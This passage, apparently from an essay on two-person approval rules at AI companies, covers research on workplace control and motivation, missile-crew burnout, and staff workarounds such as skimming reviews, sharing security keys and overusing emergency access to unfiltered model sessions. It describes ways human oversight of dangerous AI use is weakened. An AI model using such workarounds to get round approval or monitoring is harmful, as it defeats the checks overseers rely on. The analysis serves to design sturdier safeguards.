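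This was quality control, not a two-person rule, but a backlog of approvals could force the same choice between stopping work and letting things through. Anthropic did not say whether overload led its reviewers to wrongly dismiss some of the flags. The company has since described automated review of infrastructure code changes before they take effect. This reduces the load on human reviewers, but a two-person rule would still require a second person.

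### Do people work less well when someone controls them?

Since an influential 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, economists have worried that controls can reduce motivation. In the experiment, one player chose how much costly effort to make for another, who could first set a minimum. Setting a minimum tended to reduce effort, apparently because it signalled distrust.

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) describes later experiments with more mixed results. In some, the loss of goodwill was too small to cancel the benefits of control. Fewer people reduced their effort in online experiments than in laboratory ones. In one experiment the harm disappeared when people regarded the monitoring as legitimate, but in another, even weak monitoring reduced effort when the people involved had social ties.

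Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, tested the idea on online workers who didn't know they were in a study. The workers earned $1 for extracting information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, and could skip any they declared unreadable. They then did a second set, for which half of them learned that they would get no money if they declared more than eight photographs unreadable.

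The limit reduced correct answers by 5.5% on average. Workers who had put the most time into the first set did 8.7% worse, while the less motivated did not get worse. Performance fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs and did not change significantly on the easiest. These results are worrying for an AI company because it depends on motivated people doing difficult work. If the output of 200 researchers fell by 5.5%, the company would in effect lose the work of 11 of them, much more than the work of four or five approvers.

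That is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Herz and Zihlmann deliberately designed a control that would do almost nothing to stop lazy workers, who could declare a photograph readable and type nonsense, so it showed distrust with little benefit. By contrast, a researcher can see why her company wants a second person to approve an unfiltered session on pathogens, and she may never need to request such a session.

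Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found the opposite effect on performance. They paired 244 workers with managers and had the workers move on-screen sliders to the exact midpoint. Workers performed better when the manager chose to impose a minimum, but they became less likely to entrust the manager with any money in a later game. A minimum imposed by an algorithm did not improve performance, but workers seemed to resent it less. Staff might likewise take an approval rule less personally if software applies it to everyone than if a manager decides whom to check.

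A field experiment at a large German bakery chain came closer to ordinary working life. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked staff which of the shops' checklists took the most time for the least value. The company then dropped two of the most disliked checklists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose, by 2–3% according to the 2023 version of the paper, and far fewer managers left. Measurable workplace problems did not increase.

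RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports that employees' sense that management trusted them rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The benefit did not seem to come from the time saved. The gains were concentrated in shops where regional managers had predicted that dropping the checklists would help. Across the whole chain, the company later abolished a checklist that staff found demeaning, but kept one that helped them coordinate production.

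An AI developer could copy the survey more safely than the experiment. A bakery that drops a useful check will probably notice dirty ovens or missing bread within weeks, but a company that stops requiring approval for unfiltered biology sessions could go years without an incident even if the decision was terrible. The developer should try removing approvals only where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and easy enough to repair.

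### Burnout among missile crews

Missile officers work under a much stricter two-person rule than any AI company is likely to adopt, and many of them have been miserable. In November 2012 the commander of the US missile force asked for help with job stress, and the Air Force had RAND study the problem (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2015, *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*). The 13 launch officers in the study averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale where 4 or more counted as burnout (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). One participant said people no longer cared whether things went properly: "We just don't want to get in trouble" (Lincoln Daily News).

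There is little sign that working in pairs was to blame. Fox News' *A summary of highlights from RAND survey* lists complaints about too little autonomy, frequent inspections, remote bases and unpredictable schedules. Twenty junior airmen who guarded the missiles also averaged 4.4, although they had no launch keys. The sample was also small, and an Air Force spokesman pointed out that other surveys had more than 3,500 participants.

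The punishments for mistakes seem to have done more damage. An internal Air Force review found that leaders' demand for zero defects had worsened morale and encouraged dishonesty, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. Officers at Malmstrom cheated on their tests because they needed perfect scores to get promoted to jobs above ground. In a survey there, 60% of respondents said their squadron leaders knew about the cheating.

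An AI company could make the same mistake with its approvers. If it disciplines an approver whenever a request he approved goes wrong, he will refuse useful work and have reason to hide his errors. If it criticises him only for delays, he will approve everything. It would be fairer to judge him on whether he made the required checks, and to blame the requester for a well-hidden deception.

### How the rule can protect staff

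An approver can help clear an innocent colleague. Suppose that instructions for growing a pathogen appear online and resemble something the company's model wrote. Investigators will suspect everyone who used the model without its filters. The logs may show that one researcher asked about that organism, but not why. If an approver agreed to her plan beforehand, the company has a record of her purpose from before anyone had a reason to invent one, and the approver can confirm it.

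The rule can also make an employee a less attractive target for threats, since she can't give an extortionist what he wants by herself. But this protection is limited if the extortionist knows which two people he needs. The gang in the Northern Bank robbery that Pedersen described knew this, and seized two households instead of one.

Random assignment would help because nobody could know in advance which approver to threaten. If a gang controlled one requester and one of 50 approvers, there would be a 2% chance that the requester's submission went to the approver it controlled. Random assignment deters a gang only if the gang knows about it, so a company has a reason to publish the rule while keeping the approvers' names secret.

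Milder pressure is probably more common. A manager who is late for a launch may ask an engineer to turn off monitoring "just for tonight". She can refuse more easily if the software requires a second person's approval, because she doesn't have to accuse the manager of anything. This protection disappears if senior staff are exempt, and everyone else will see the exemption as a sign that the company distrusts only them.

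Sharing a decision means sharing the blame if it goes badly, which can be a relief to someone doing dangerous work. But officials in Verbel's game became more willing to cause harm when another player had to take part. The company can limit this effect by making the requester responsible for the truth of what she wrote and the approver responsible for having checked the plan, the model and the permissions.

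### How people get around a slow rule

When approval is slow, people look for ways around the delay, and the easiest is a quicker review. Suppose approvers are busy 90% of the time with ten-minute reviews, and requests wait an average of 90 minutes. If they cut each review to five minutes, they are busy only 45% of the time and the average wait falls to about four minutes. Their colleagues would welcome the change, and no one could tell from the speed figures that the approvers had started to skim. Boredom also tempts approvers to skim, because almost all the requests they see are harmless.

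Two researchers who constantly need each other's approval may also start sharing credentials. One might leave his security key in a drawer so the other can use it without interrupting him. The log would still show two people even though only one made the decision. This can be worse than having no rule, because investigators and managers will trust a false record.

Slow approval also tempts people to use emergency access. If the normal route takes 90 minutes and the emergency route takes one, a researcher with a deadline will count more requests as emergencies. Someone can properly investigate five emergencies a year, but at 20 a week the investigations become a formality, and a malicious request can go unnoticed among those made out of impatience. DORA advises making the normal process for software changes fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies as well.

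A company can watch for these problems in its records. Reviews that take eight seconds, two accounts that always approve requests from the same desk, and a jump in emergency access before each product launch suggest that staff have stopped following the rule. The company may need to fix the queue before disciplining anyone.

### Making approval cheaper

Requiring approval for fewer requests helps more than speeding up each approval. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have no time for the ones that need concentration. At the company with 200 researchers, requiring approval for only 2% of requests would leave about four a day to review.

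One approver on duty could handle those four. He would be busy about 8% of the time, and a request sent during working hours would wait less than a minute on average. The company would have to accept that he was mostly not reviewing, since his spare time keeps the wait short. He could answer email or do other interruptible work, and nobody else would have to stop what they were doing. Different people could take the duty each half-day, on an unpublished rota that the software draws at random.

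Some requests would need a specialist who was not on duty, so researchers could book those reviews in advance. If the specialist did not open a request by the agreed time, the software could send it to another qualified person chosen at random. The software should never approve a request because time has run out, since requesters could then avoid review by submitting requests when all the reviewers were asleep.

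A company should also tell staff which actions need approval, what a good request contains and how long the answer will take. DORA found that teams performed better when they understood the approval process, even if the process stayed heavy. Reviewing also has to count as part of the approver's job. If promotions depend only on published research or finished code, every careful review takes time from the work that earns promotion, and the people best qualified to judge dangerous requests will try to avoid the duty.
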